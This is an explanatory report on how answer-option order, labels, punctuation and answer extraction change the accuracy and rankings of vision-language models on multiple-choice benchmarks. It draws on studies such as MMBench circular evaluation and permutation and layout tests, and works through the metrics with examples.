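# How prompt format changes the answers of vision-language models, and why benchmark accuracy can overstate their reliability

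## What does a vision-language model's benchmark score measure?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and scanned forms, answer questions about medical images and operate software from screenshots. Developers compare VLMs by their accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are multiple choice. A typical item shows a photograph, asks how many apples are in it and offers four numbers labeled A to D. The model replies with a letter, and its score is the percentage of replies that match the answer key.

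A model's benchmark score depends partly on whether it can do the task, such as counting the apples in an image. It also depends on how the benchmark's designers laid out the answer options and how their software converted the model's output into an answer letter.

### From image to answer

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model. The vision encoder divides the picture into small square patches and computes a list of numbers, called features, for each. The language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and represents each token as a vector, called an embedding. The projector converts the image features into vectors of the same length as these embeddings. In the Qwen 2.5 VL models, the patch vectors enter the language model's context just as the embedding of any other token does (*A failure of Imagination*,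 2026). Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, write the model's input as a concatenation of text tokens and projected image tokens.

The number of image tokens depends on the resolution. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained several models for comparison in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*. These models turn an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 tokens, one for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels. Doubling the sides to 448 pixels gives 1,024 tokens. Some projectors reduce the number of tokens. Qwen3-VL, for example, merges each two-by-two block of features into one token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Developers usually train the vision encoder separately beforehand, but Brown and colleagues point to Kimi K3, whose developers trained the encoder from scratch together with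 the rest of the model. They also point to a group of models that depart from the three-part design by having no encoder and feeding patches straight into the language model.

The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software selects one (the most probable, if random sampling is off), and the process repeats with that token added to the input. In a multiple-choice test, the whole answer may be a single token such as "B", in which case the information the model extracted from the picture can affect the answer only through the probabilities of a few letters.

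A score on a visual benchmark partly measures the language model. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested three versions of a VLM called LLaVA on *MMBench*, a benchmark of about 3,200 multiple-choice questions about images. The versions shared a vision encoder and image-and-text training data, and differed only in their language model. Accuracy was 63.4% with a 7-billion-parameter language model, 66.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model from the same family, and 72.3% with a stronger 20-billion-parameter model.

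### One question, taken apart

Multiple choice is popular because free-text answers are hard to grade. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an exact-match grader marks "bicycle" wrong because the answer key has "bike". Offering options removes that problem, but someone has to decide how to print them. Together, those decisions make up the prompt format. The table shows the parts of an apple-counting question from MMBench, with a typical instruction added.

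| Part | Symbol | In this question | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | *q* | How many apples are there in the image? | none: this is what the test asks |
| Option labels | *I* | capital letters, A to D | lowercase letters, numbers, Roman numerals |
| Delimiter, between label and option | *d* | full stop | colon, closing bracket, a pair of brackets |
| Separator, between one option and the next | *s* | semicolon | comma, line break |
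| Option order | *π* | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 23 other orders |
| Instruction | *In* | reply with the letter only | any other wording |

Rosenthal and colleagues give a formula for assembling the parts. They group the labels, delimiter and separator as *F* = (*I*, *d*, *s*), and write *o* for the text of an option, *i* for its label and *π*(1) for the number of the option that comes first. Written out for *n* options, their formula is:

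$$T(q, F, \pi) = q \parallel i_{\pi(1)}\, d\, o_{\pi(1)}\; s\; i_{\pi(2)}\, d\, o_{\pi(2)}\; s\; \cdots\; s\; i_{\pi(n)}\, d\, o_{\pi(n)} \parallel In$$

The double bar means "followed by". The prompt consists of the question, then the label, delimiter and text of each of the *n* options, with the separator between one option and the next, and then the instruction. Taken literally, this notation moves each label with its option, so a reordered list might begin with C. In the usual reordering tests, only the option texts move, and the labels stay in order from A to D, top to bottom. Writing this would require *i* with the plain subscripts 1, 2 and so on in place of *π*(1), *π*(2) and so on.

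A published accuracy measures how well a model performs with a particular prompt, and the same question can be presented in many ways. Rosenthal and colleagues tested 48 layouts, made by combining four label sets, four delimiters and three separators. Four options can also be arranged in 24 orders, so there are 1,152 ways to print the apple question without changing the instruction. A benchmark normally uses one of them, and the choice differs between benchmarks. MMBench uses capital letters, full stops and semicolons, while A-OKVQA, a set of questions that call for general knowledge, uses lowercase letters in double brackets and puts each option on a new line. The instruction can vary too. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) assembled 61 types of prompt for the same task, and it notes that published results often show a model's best case, obtained with carefully selected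 prompts.

### From output to score

Software can identify the model's choice in two ways. It can pick the label (A, B, C or D) with the highest probability at the first step of generation, or it can let the model write an answer and then extract a letter from the text.

The two methods can give different answers for the same model and question, because a model trained for conversation may open with "Sure" or a refusal, and the probabilities at that first position are then a poor guide to the option it will choose. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured this disagreement in text-only language models. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the two methods picked different options on 51.4% of questions in MMLU, a large exam of general knowledge. Its accuracy was 34.9% by first-token probability and 41.0% by written answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a wider gap for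 another small model, Gemma-7b-Inst, which scored 30.2% by first-token probability and 50.8% by written answer. These models are old, and the gap shrank with model size, to under two points for the largest Llama 2 model. Written answers do not always score higher. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, so it scored zero on that section when Wang and colleagues graded the text.

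Extracting the answer from a model's reply can also introduce errors. Liu and colleagues first look for a letter with simple rules and, if that fails, ask GPT-4 to match the reply to an option. The second step raised the score of VisualGLM-6B, an early VLM, from 39.9% to 63.1% without any change to the model. GPT-4 agreed with human readers on 91.5% of the replies that the rules could not parse, so some error remains. Ismithdeen and colleagues checked their extraction by hand for two models and found that it matched a human reading in more than 99% of cases, helped by prompts that explicitly required a letter.

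Rosenthal and colleagues grade more strictly, marking "A." wrong if the key is "A". This affects one of their most striking results. LLaVA-OneVision, a VLM with a 7-billion-parameter language model, scored 42.4% on A-OKVQA in the benchmark's own format and 90.8% when a full stop replaced the double brackets. But in the benchmark's format, only 47.5% of its replies were valid labels, and about 89% of those were correct (42.4 divided by 47.5). Most of the gap between the two scores therefore comes from replies that the grader could not accept, though Rosenthal and colleagues judge that such failures play a minor role across all their models, which may well be right. Whether these failures would affect a user depends on how strictly the user's software parses replies.

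### Accuracy, flips and the worst case

Suppose now that the grader works, and that an evaluator asks every question several times, changing only the presentation. Several measures become available.

Mean accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every presentation tried. A flip is a change in the content of the answer, and the flip rate is the share of questions with at least one flip. Content matters here rather than the letter because reordering the options moves the right answer to a new letter. If a model replies "A" to the apple question in every rotation of the options, it has given four different answers: 4, 3, 2 and 1.

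Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, define the flip rate in this way for *K* presentations of each question and note that it can only rise as *K* grows, since another presentation may expose a new disagreement but can never remove an old one. A flip rate without its *K* is therefore hard to interpret. (Some models also change their answers when exactly the same input arrives twice, and a careful study subtracts that background.)

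Circular evaluation, which Liu and colleagues introduced with MMBench, measures worst-case accuracy across rotations of the answer options. The evaluator moves the options one place at a time, so a question with four options appears four times. The question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly every time. In their apple example, the model correctly answers 4 in three rotations but answers 1 in the other, so it fails the question. This greatly reduces the effect of lucky guesses. Someone guessing independently among four options scores 25% in a single pass and about 0.4% under circular evaluation. The method still tests only four of the 24 possible orders.

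Researchers use the name "circular evaluation" for two different calculations. Rosenthal and colleagues rotate the options but count every rotation as a separate question, which turns the 1,145 questions of A-OKVQA into 4,580, and they report the mean. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) calls this version "soft-circular" and the all-or-nothing version "hard-circular". The soft score can exceed the ordinary one, because questions with more options are counted more times and some of them are easy. Researchers still use the all-or-nothing version for MMBench, for instance in *Learning from Another Angle* (2026), and the rest of this report uses "circular evaluation" in that sense.

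An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. A model answers 100 questions in four rotations each.

| Questions | Result over four rotations | Correct answers | Passes circular evaluation | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | right every time | 240 | yes | no |
| 20 | right three times, wrong once | 60 | no | yes |
| 20 | wrong every time, with the same answer | 0 | no | no |
| **100** | | **300 of 400: 75%** | **60%** | **20%** |

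The same 400 answers give a mean accuracy of 75%, a circular accuracy of 60% and a flip rate of 20%. An ordinary benchmark uses a single order, so its score could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It would be 60% if the model got all twenty unstable questions wrong in the order the designers chose, and 80% if it got them all right.

### What flips imply about errors

A flip rate requires no answer key, only a comparison of the model's answers with one another. It nevertheless reveals something about accuracy. Take *N* questions, each with one correct answer, and *K* presentations of each, which makes *N* × *K* answers. Let *F* be the flip rate. On each of the *F* × *N* flipped questions the model has given at least two different answers, and at most one of them can be correct. Each flipped question therefore contributes at least one wrong answer, and there are at least *F* × *N* wrong answers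 in all. Dividing by the total number of answers gives

$$\text{mean error} \geq \frac{F}{K}$$

In the example, the bound is 20% divided by 4, or 5%, while the actual error is 25%. The bound is weak because it counts only one wrong answer per flipped question, and it weakens as *K* grows. For instance, a flip rate of 30% over six presentations guarantees only that the error is at least 5%. The same reasoning gives a tighter limit on worst-case accuracy. The model cannot answer a flipped question correctly every time, so worst-case accuracy is at most 100% minus the flip rate, or 80% here.

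All of this assumes that changing the presentation does not change the correct answer. That assumption fails if the options are reordered and one of them reads "both A and B", or if the images are shuffled and the question asks about "the second image". Paruchuri and colleagues had to exclude 52 of the 70 items they had drawn from one multi-image benchmark for this kind of reason.

A low flip rate, however, does not imply high accuracy. In the example, the model gives the same wrong answer to twenty questions however the options are ordered. A model that did this on every question would have a flip rate of zero and an accuracy of zero. Stability under reordering rules out only errors that depend on option order, so measuring accuracy still requires an answer key.

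### Accuracy on a test and reliability in use

Benchmark designers choose a layout and keep it. Paruchuri and colleagues point out that in a working system, the order of the material is set by retrieval software, the program that schedules an agent's tools, or a clinical or consumer interface, and the person asking usually cannot choose it. They conclude that accuracy on a single ordering overstates reliability wherever people expect the same evidence to yield the same answer.

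How much benchmark accuracy overstates a model's reliability depends on how the model is used. If a company's software always prints its questions in one fixed layout, what matters is the accuracy in that layout, which the company can measure. If the layout varies from case to case much as the rotations do, the model in the example will be right 75% of the time. If consistency matters in itself, neither accuracy figure is enough. Suppose two insurance clerks send the same photograph through two screens that list the options in two different rotations, picked at random. On each of the twenty unstable questions, one of the four rotations produces a different answer from the other three. Half of all possible pairs of rotations include that one, so the clerks can expect to disagree on about ten questions in a hundred. They will agree on the twenty questions that the model always gets wrong, so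 comparing their screens will not reveal those mistakes.

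## How much does reordering the answer options lower accuracy?

Reordering the options barely changes a VLM's average score, but it changes many of the individual answers. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open VLM from 2023, 191 questions about small details in photographs, with the options in every possible order. The model scored 41.4% in the benchmark's own order and 40.3% on average over all orders. Only 7.3% of the questions got a correct answer in every order, and the flip rate was 82.7%. (There were 24 orders for each of the 107 questions with four options, and two for each of the 84 questions with two.)

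Reordering the options usually hardly changes average accuracy. If a benchmark's designers have spread the correct answers across the positions, a reshuffle moves about as many into positions where the model does better as out of them. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese-language benchmark, shuffled the options of each question once. Accuracy changed by only −0.33% across VLMs, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. The paper concluded that option order did not explain the differences between models, which is fair for average scores. But a small net change doesn't show how many answers changed, since a hundred questions can go from right to wrong while another hundred go from wrong to right.

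### Searching for an order that fails

In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested 13 VLMs and 11 text-only language models. They tried each question with its options in different orders, stopping at the first mistake. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every possible order, which means 24 orders for four options. The resulting score is the model's worst-case accuracy.

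They took the model's answer from the probabilities of the option labels at the first step of generation, so every answer was a valid label and badly formatted replies cannot explain the drops. The table gives results for five of the VLMs on A-OKVQA and SEED-Bench, a set of about 14,000 questions about images.

| VLM | A-OKVQA, original order | A-OKVQA, every order | SEED-Bench, original order | SEED-Bench, every order |
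|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 52.91% | 0.09% | 38.36% | 5.67% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 74.06% | 51.62% | 51.61% | 25.68% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 81.31% | 36.24% | 59.17% | 12.44% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 83.32% | 47.25% | 61.50% | 18.95% |
| Emu2-Chat | 81.91% | 63.67% | 62.11% | 38.02% |

On A-OKVQA, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 81.31% with the options in their original order, but only 36.24% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all 24 orders. It answered 45% of the questions correctly in the original order but incorrectly in at least one other, so more than half of its correct answers depended on the order. Emu2-Chat had almost the same original score but fell only to 63.67%. InstructBLIP-7B scored seven points lower than LLaVA-v1.5-7B in the original order but 15 points higher when all orders had to be correct. The first LLaVA model answered only one of the 1,145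 questions (0.09%) correctly in all 24 orders.

Across all 13 VLMs and four benchmarks, accuracy dropped by 13.9 to 52.8 points, according to the paper's table. The paper's text gives a narrower range of 20 to 45. The smallest drop, for LLaVA-v1.5-13B on MMBench, is somewhat suspect because the same model lost 36 points on A-OKVQA and 43 on SEED-Bench. Larger versions of a model usually lost somewhat less than smaller ones, though the two sizes of InstructBLIP lost about the same on A-OKVQA.

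Newer VLMs have long superseded all of these models. The figures show how unstable a model's answers can be even when it scores well with one option order, but they don't show how current products behave, which a later section covers.

### What "below chance" means

Zong and colleagues also claim that reordering pushes many models below chance. They set chance at 25% for questions with four options and at 20% for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with up to five. Of the 52 VLM results in their table, 26 fall below these levels.

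Random guessing scores about 25% when each question is asked once, but these models had to answer each question correctly in all 24 orders of its options. Someone who guessed independently each time would do that with a probability of 0.25 to the power 24, or about four in a quadrillion. A model that always answers A would score zero, because the correct answer is in a different position in 18 of the 24 orders. Both would score about 25% on an ordinary test.

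Even a good model can end up under the line. Suppose a model is right with probability *p* in each order, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through all 24 is

$$P(\text{correct in all 24 orders}) = p^{24}$$

When *p* is 97%, it passes on only 48% of questions. At 94.4%, it passes on 25%, which Zong and colleagues give as the chance level. At 90%, it passes on 8%.

Real errors are not independent, because they cluster on questions that are hard for the model. If each order had given LLaVA-v1.5-7B an independent 81% chance of being right, it would have answered fewer than 1% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly in all 24 orders, whereas it actually did so for 36%. So the formula describes real models poorly, but it does show why a threshold set for one attempt makes no sense for 24 attempts.

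GPT-4 scored 2.9% under circular evaluation when it answered MMBench questions without the images. Liu and colleagues call that a random-level result, but by the standard of Zong and colleagues, it would be far below chance.

Worst-case accuracy is still informative without a comparison to chance. LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered 36% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly in every order of the options and got the other 64% wrong in at least one order. But the search stops at the first mistake, so a question the model would get wrong in only one order counts the same as one it would get wrong in 23 of the 24 orders.

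The published figures don't determine mean accuracy over the 24 orders. If the 45% of questions that passed only the original test were right in that order and no other, the mean would be 36.24 + 45.07/24, or about 38%. If every question that failed did so in exactly one order, it would be 36.24 + 63.76 × 23/24, or about 97%. A histogram by Zong and colleagues shows both patterns in text-only models on a set of science questions. Llama2-70B was right in nearly every order on a large number of questions, while several other models had many questions that they got right in only a small fraction of orders.

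The worst case matters most if another party can choose the order. For example, a seller who controls the order in which a shopping assistant lists products could keep trying orders until the assistant recommends their own.

### Is it only the position of the correct answer?

Position bias could explain the drop in accuracy, since a model that rarely picks B will usually fail when the correct answer is moved there. Zong and colleagues tested this mainly on text-only models, using the MMLU exam, so the figures below are not VLM results. An appendix reports a similar analysis for VLMs on A-OKVQA, and they say the findings carry over. They put the correct answer in the same position on every question and repeated this for each of the four positions. They then compared the scores with those from circular evaluation, which tries four rotations of the options, and from all 24 possible orders.

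| Text-only model | Original order | Correct answer always in one position, worst to best | Circular evaluation | All 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 40.9% | 30.7% (C) to 60.0% (A) | 27.3% | 6.2% |
| Llama2-70B | 64.7% | 62.4% (D) to 67.5% (C) | 48.2% | 33.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 48.6% | 37.9% (D) to 63.2% (B) | 20.2% | 18.1% |
| InternLM-20B | 59.1% | 51.1% (A) to 68.8% (B) | 35.0% | 29.5% |

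Llama2-7B is clearly biased toward option A, but it scores above the 25% expected from guessing whichever position the correct answer is in. Its score falls to 6.2% when it must answer a question correctly in all 24 orders of the options. Zong and colleagues conclude that position bias cannot explain the drop in accuracy. However, the scores are not directly comparable, because the model gets 30.7% with one attempt per question, whereas the 6.2% counts only questions it answers correctly all 24 times.

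The last two columns are better evidence. Circular evaluation already puts the correct answer in every position. If its position were all that mattered, the other 20 orders would expose no further mistakes. For Llama2-7B, they cut the score from 27.3% to 6.2%, and for Llama2-70B from 48.2% to 33.2%. For Vicuna-7B, the four rotations had already caught nearly everything. So for some models at least, the arrangement of the wrong options matters too. (One row of the original table must contain an error. MPT-7B scores 2.4% over the four rotations and 3.5% over all 24 orders, which include those four.)

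Cheng and colleagues give an example in which the VLM LLaVA-v1.5-7B changes its answer when only the three wrong options are reordered. The question is which cartoon character is on a clock, and the correct answer, Mickey Mouse, is the second option in both versions. The model answers "Mickey Mouse" in the first version and "Bugs Bunny" in the second.

Zong and colleagues infer that models rely on relationships between the options. They may be right, but a fixed preference for one position could also produce this pattern. In the apple question, suppose a model scores each option for plausibility, and its only bias is to add 0.3 to whichever comes first. The correct answer, 4, scores 1.0 before this addition, 3 scores 0.8, and 2 and 1 score 0.1 each. With 4 kept in second place, the model gets the question wrong if 3 comes first, because 3 then totals 1.1. It gets the question right if 1 comes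 first, because 1 then totals only 0.4.

The test therefore rules out an explanation based solely on the position of the correct answer. There is also some evidence against the simple plausibility-and-bonus explanation. When Zong and colleagues applied a fixed correction for each model's preferred labels, worst-case accuracy hardly improved, rising from 6.2% to 6.4% for Llama2-7B. They also found that the orders that led a model to answer incorrectly depended partly on the option labels.

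### Fewer options, fewer orders

Reordering can lower accuracy substantially even when each question has only one wrong option, and so only two possible orders. Zong and colleagues tested this on the MMLU questions, again with text-only models. Llama2-70B scored 75.2% on two-option questions in the original order, but 45.9% when it had to be right in both orders. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 79.3% to 50.8%, and was the only one of the 11 models to stay above 50%, which Zong and colleagues mark as chance.

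The same correction applies here. Random guessing gets both answers right 25% of the time, so four of the 11 models score below chance instead of ten.

When a question has two options, a model that is right in one order and wrong in the other must have picked the same position both times. A guesser does this on half the questions and is right in both orders on 25%. A model that has a reasonable score in one order, but is right in both orders on much less than 25% of questions, is picking the same position more often than a guesser would.

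An appendix reports the same test on VLMs. On MMBench questions cut down to two options, LLaVA-7B answered 59.4% correctly in the original order, but only 3.7% correctly in both the original and swapped orders. It therefore picked the same position twice on at least 55.7% of the questions. InstructBLIP-13B's accuracy fell much less on SEED-Bench, from 72.8% in the original order to 57.2% in both orders.

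Some of the other VLM results are hard to explain. On A-OKVQA, InstructBLIP-7B's worst-case accuracy was 51.6% with four options but 45.9% with three, even though three options should be easier because there is one fewer wrong answer and only six possible orders instead of 24. Still, the VLM and text-only results both show that reordering can lower accuracy even when a question has few options.

### Four orders instead of 24

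Testing every order takes many model runs, so most researchers who want a stricter score use circular evaluation. This method rotates the answer options and counts a question as correct only if the model answers every rotation correctly. Liu and colleagues wanted to stop lucky guesses from hiding differences between models. Some VLMs favored particular letters, which made their guesses more likely to be right when the correct answer had one of those letters. An evaluator can stop as soon as the model fails one rotation, so with four options the method takes less than four times as much computation as an ordinary test.

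On the public part of MMBench, all 21 VLMs scored lower under circular evaluation than in a single pass. The drops ranged from 4.7 points for InternLM-XComposer2 to 34.1 for OpenFlamingo v2, which went from 36.7% to 2.6%. Three of the four proprietary models lost between 8.7 and 11.7 points, and the fourth, Qwen-VL-Plus, lost 16.6. Refusals explain at most a small part of GPT-4v's loss. It declined to answer in 1.8% of all passes, mostly when asked to identify celebrities, and one refusal is enough to fail a question. But counting every refused question as correct would raise its score on the test part of the benchmark only from 74.3% to 76.2%.

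The stricter score also changed the order of the models, as adding the published drops back to the circular scores shows.

| VLM | Single pass | Circular evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 85.1% | 74.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1% | 76.4% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| CogVLM-Chat-17B | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 75.8% | 67.2% |

InternLM-XComposer2 moves from third place to first when scoring changes from a single pass to circular evaluation, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in all four option orders. CogVLM-Chat-17B is two points ahead of LLaVA-v1.5-13B in a single pass but five points behind it under circular evaluation, so a buyer comparing their scores would choose a different model under each method.

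*Order Matters* (Tan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) found similar drops for six VLMs on the four-option questions of MMBench. InternVL-Chat-v1.5 lost the least, falling from 84.9% to 79.3%, and Qwen-VL-Chat lost the most, falling from 71.8% to 55.8%. This 16-point drop is fairly close to the 17.4 points that Liu and colleagues had measured for Qwen-VL-Chat.

These drops are much smaller than most of those that Zong and colleagues report. LLaVA-v1.5-7B lost 11.2 points on MMBench over four rotations, but 42.2 points in Zong and colleagues' test of all possible orders. Testing more orders must explain some of the gap, because adding orders can only lower a worst-case score. It does not explain all of it, because the two studies also used different versions of the questions and different methods of reading the answers.

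For the same reason, worst-case scores are not comparable between questions with different numbers of options. *MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark of questions about Japanese comics, includes questions with up to seven options. Under circular evaluation, a model must answer a seven-option question correctly in all seven rotations (a full search would need 5,040 orders). *MangaUB* therefore adds a second score for questions with more than four options. It counts a question as correct if the model's most frequent answer across the rotations is right, so one bad order no longer decides the result.

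### A score meant to correct for position bias

Tan and colleagues argue that circular evaluation tests robustness but does not remove the unfair advantage a model gets when the correct answer sits in its favorite position. They propose position-invariant accuracy (PIA) instead. The evaluator asks each of *N* questions *M* times, with the correct answer in each of the *M* positions in turn. For each position *i*, let *a*ᵢ be the model's accuracy when the correct answer is there, and let *s*ᵢ be the share of its picks of that position, over the whole test, that are correct. PIA is the average of the products:

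$$\text{PIA} = \frac{a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + \cdots + a_M s_M}{M}$$

If a model picks A far too often, many of those picks are wrong, and its correct answers in A earn less credit.

All six VLMs scored lower on PIA than under circular evaluation. IDEFICS-v2, for example, scored 83.9% in a single pass, 76.9% under circular evaluation and 70.2% on PIA. Tan and colleagues say PIA scores are lower because the metric penalizes blind choices of A or D.

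PIA is lower than accuracy even for a model with no position bias. Suppose such a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly wherever the correct answer is placed. It picks each position *N* times, and *aN* of those picks are correct. Both shares then equal *a* in every position, so PIA equals *a*². An accuracy of 83.9% gives 70.3%, almost exactly the PIA of IDEFICS-v2. For all six models, the published PIA is within two points of the square of the single-pass accuracy.

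The formula also doesn't work as intended in an extreme case. With four options, a model that guesses at random has a PIA of 6.25%, and so does a model that always answers A, if the positions it never picks count as zero. PIA therefore adds very little to ordinary accuracy here, and a low value is not evidence of position bias.

### Which positions, and which questions?

Tan and colleagues compared IDEFICS-v2's accuracy across the four positions of the correct answer, leaving out the questions it answered correctly in all four. The model was most accurate when the correct answer came last if the options were text, and when it came first or last if they were images.

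Position bias varies between model families. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) compares families of VLMs on questions about where things are in a picture, including a test with all 24 orders of four options. It divides a model's accuracy at its worst position for the correct answer by its accuracy at its best, so a ratio of 1 means no position bias. Models in the LLaVA family always did best when the correct answer came first, and their ratios ranged from 0.33 to 0.67. Qwen models had ratios of at least 0.85 on every dataset and question format. Benchmark designers therefore cannot make a test fair to every model by choosing one position for the correct answer.

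A model's answers can be unstable even when its ratio is near 1. In the MMLU test above, the text-only Llama2-70B had a ratio of 0.93 but lost about half of its correct answers when it had to be right in all 24 orders. Its mistakes were spread almost evenly over the positions, so they canceled out in the averages.

The effect also appears in newer models and on benchmarks other than MMBench. In *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 VLMs on MMBench, MMMU (college-level exam questions) and CVQA (questions about images from many cultures). They found that answers were sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the image or the text came first.

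In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small VLM, showed stronger preferences for particular positions and labels as the questions got harder. We would expect this if a preference for a position acts roughly like a small bonus, which can decide the answer when two options look about equally good but not when one is clearly right. A reordering test on easy questions may therefore make a model look steadier than it is on hard ones.

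## How much do wording and layout change scores and model rankings?

Changing the labels and punctuation around the answer options usually moves a VLM's score by a few points. In a few combinations of model and layout, the score collapses, which can change how models rank. Rewording the prompt can have larger effects, mostly when it changes the task.

### The same questions in 48 layouts

Rosenthal and colleagues tested seven open VLMs, whose language models have about 4 to 7 billion parameters, on five benchmarks, presenting the questions in 48 layouts. They averaged each score over rotations of the answer options, so a model's preference for one position should not distort the comparison. They also turned off random sampling, so it does not cause differences between layouts. The main experiment produced 6.8 million answers.

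The table gives the highest and lowest of the 48 scores on A-OKVQA for six of the models. The grader accepted only an exact label, so the fourth column gives the share of replies that were valid in the lowest-scoring layout. The last column divides the lowest score by that share to give the accuracy on valid replies.

| VLM | Highest | Lowest | Valid replies at lowest | Accuracy on valid replies |
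|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 78.7% | 77.1% | 100% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.2% | 85.1% | 100% | 85.1% |
| Phi-3.5 | 81.1% | 69.9% | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Phi-4 | 83.0% | 68.3% | 85.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 86.8% | 35.8% | 44.1% | 81.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 91.1% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 87.0% |

Rosenthal and colleagues' main example is milder than the case in the last row. LLaVA-OneVision scores 42.4% and ranks second to last with A-OKVQA's own layout, but scores 89.9% and ranks first with capitals, full stops and commas.

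Most of these large drops come from replies that the grader rejected. Counting only valid replies, each model's accuracy is within six points of its best score. This slightly overstates accuracy if models give valid replies more often on easy questions, but the error must be small for the models whose replies were valid 85% of the time. The seventh model, LLaVA-1.5, follows the same pattern. It scored 79.1% in its best layout and 8.3% in one where only a tenth of its replies were valid.

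The drop in score also depends on a particular combination of labels and punctuation. With commas between the options, LLaVA-OneVision scores 90.6% when the labels are (A), (B), (C) and (D), but 3.8% when they are (a), (b), (c) and (d). Double brackets alone don't cause the drop, since both sets of labels have them. Neither do lowercase letters, since the model scores 89.5% with lowercase letters and full stops.

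Rosenthal and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each part of the layout adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, whatever the other parts are. Compared with a baseline of lowercase letters, a closing bracket and commas, capitals add about six points on average, numbers add five, double brackets subtract six, and line breaks add one. All of these effects are statistically significant. But because each effect is fixed, the drop in score from "(a)" is split between the lowercase letters and the brackets, so switching to capitals alone should not be expected to add six points. Most of the vision-language models would gain almost nothing from it.

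### From first place to last

Some drops remain even when nearly every reply is valid. The next table compares two layouts of A-OKVQA that differ only in their labels. Both put a full stop after the label and start each option on a new line. In both layouts, at least 96% of each model's replies were valid.

| VLM | Labels A, B, C, D | Rank | Labels I, II, III, IV | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 91.1% | 1 | 59.9% | 7 |
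| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.0% | 2 | 86.2% | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 86.6% | 3 | 85.0% | 2 |
| Phi-4 | 82.6% | 4 | 78.2% | 4 |
| Phi-3.5 | 81.0% | 5 | 80.1% | 3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.1% | 6 | 77.6% | 6 |
| Gemma-3 | 78.6% | 7 | 77.8% | 5 |

LLaVA-OneVision drops from first place to last when the options are labeled with Roman numerals. Rosenthal and colleagues found that it strongly favors some of the numerals over others. Unreadable replies cannot explain the drop, because 99.4% of its replies were valid. Replacing the line breaks between options with commas raises its score with Roman numerals by 21 points, to 80.7%, though the same change makes almost no difference with capital letters.

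Few benchmarks use Roman numerals. Nine of the 48 layouts are more ordinary, combining capital letters with a full stop, a colon or a closing bracket. In all nine, the top four models on A-OKVQA are LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen2-VL and Phi-4, in that order, and only the bottom three change places. Much of the instability on this benchmark therefore comes from layouts that a careful evaluator would avoid.

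Some benchmarks use layouts that lower models' scores. A-OKVQA's own layout is among the worst for three of the seven models. MMMU and its successor MMMU-Pro print their labels as "(A)". On A-OKVQA, with each option on its own line, Qwen2-VL scores 86.6% with "A." but 79.0% with "(A)". Most of this drop again comes from the grading, because only 91.8% of the replies to "(A)" were counted as valid, and about 86% of those were correct.

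On MME-RealWorld-Lite, a benchmark of 1,919 questions with five options each, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL trade places when the options switch between two fairly ordinary layouts. Phi-4 leads by 47.8% to 44.8% when the layout uses lowercase letters, full stops and commas, but Qwen2.5-VL leads by 47.5% to 45.5% when numbers replace the letters. Nearly all the replies were valid. A buyer choosing between the two models would get a different recommendation depending on the layout used.

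On the other three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL came first in all 48 layouts. The order of the other models still changed on MMBench and on V\*Bench, which asks about small details in high-resolution photographs. The ranking changed least on HRBench-4K, a set of 200 questions about high-resolution images.

The model ranking on HRBench-4K stays steady because the models' average scores are far apart, even though individual scores can change a lot. LLaVA-OneVision falls from 65.0% to 34.3% when Roman numerals replace capital letters, but the seven models' averages range from 29.9% to 69.6%. On A-OKVQA, five of the seven averages lie between 78.0% and 82.0%, so a shift of two or three points in one model's score is enough to change the ranking.

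Some of the reversals are also too small to be meaningful. On MMBench with colons and line breaks, Qwen2-VL moves ahead of LLaVA-OneVision into second place by 85.56% to 85.54%, a difference of one answer out of the 4,876 given for each layout.

Rosenthal and colleagues compared model rankings under each benchmark's own layout with rankings by average score over all 48 layouts. On A-OKVQA and HRBench-4K, three of the seven models rank the same either way, but on V\*Bench only one does. The average isn't necessarily the right reference, though, because it counts Roman numerals and "(a)" as heavily as plain capitals. For example, LLaVA-OneVision ranks third on A-OKVQA by this average but first in every layout that uses capital letters.

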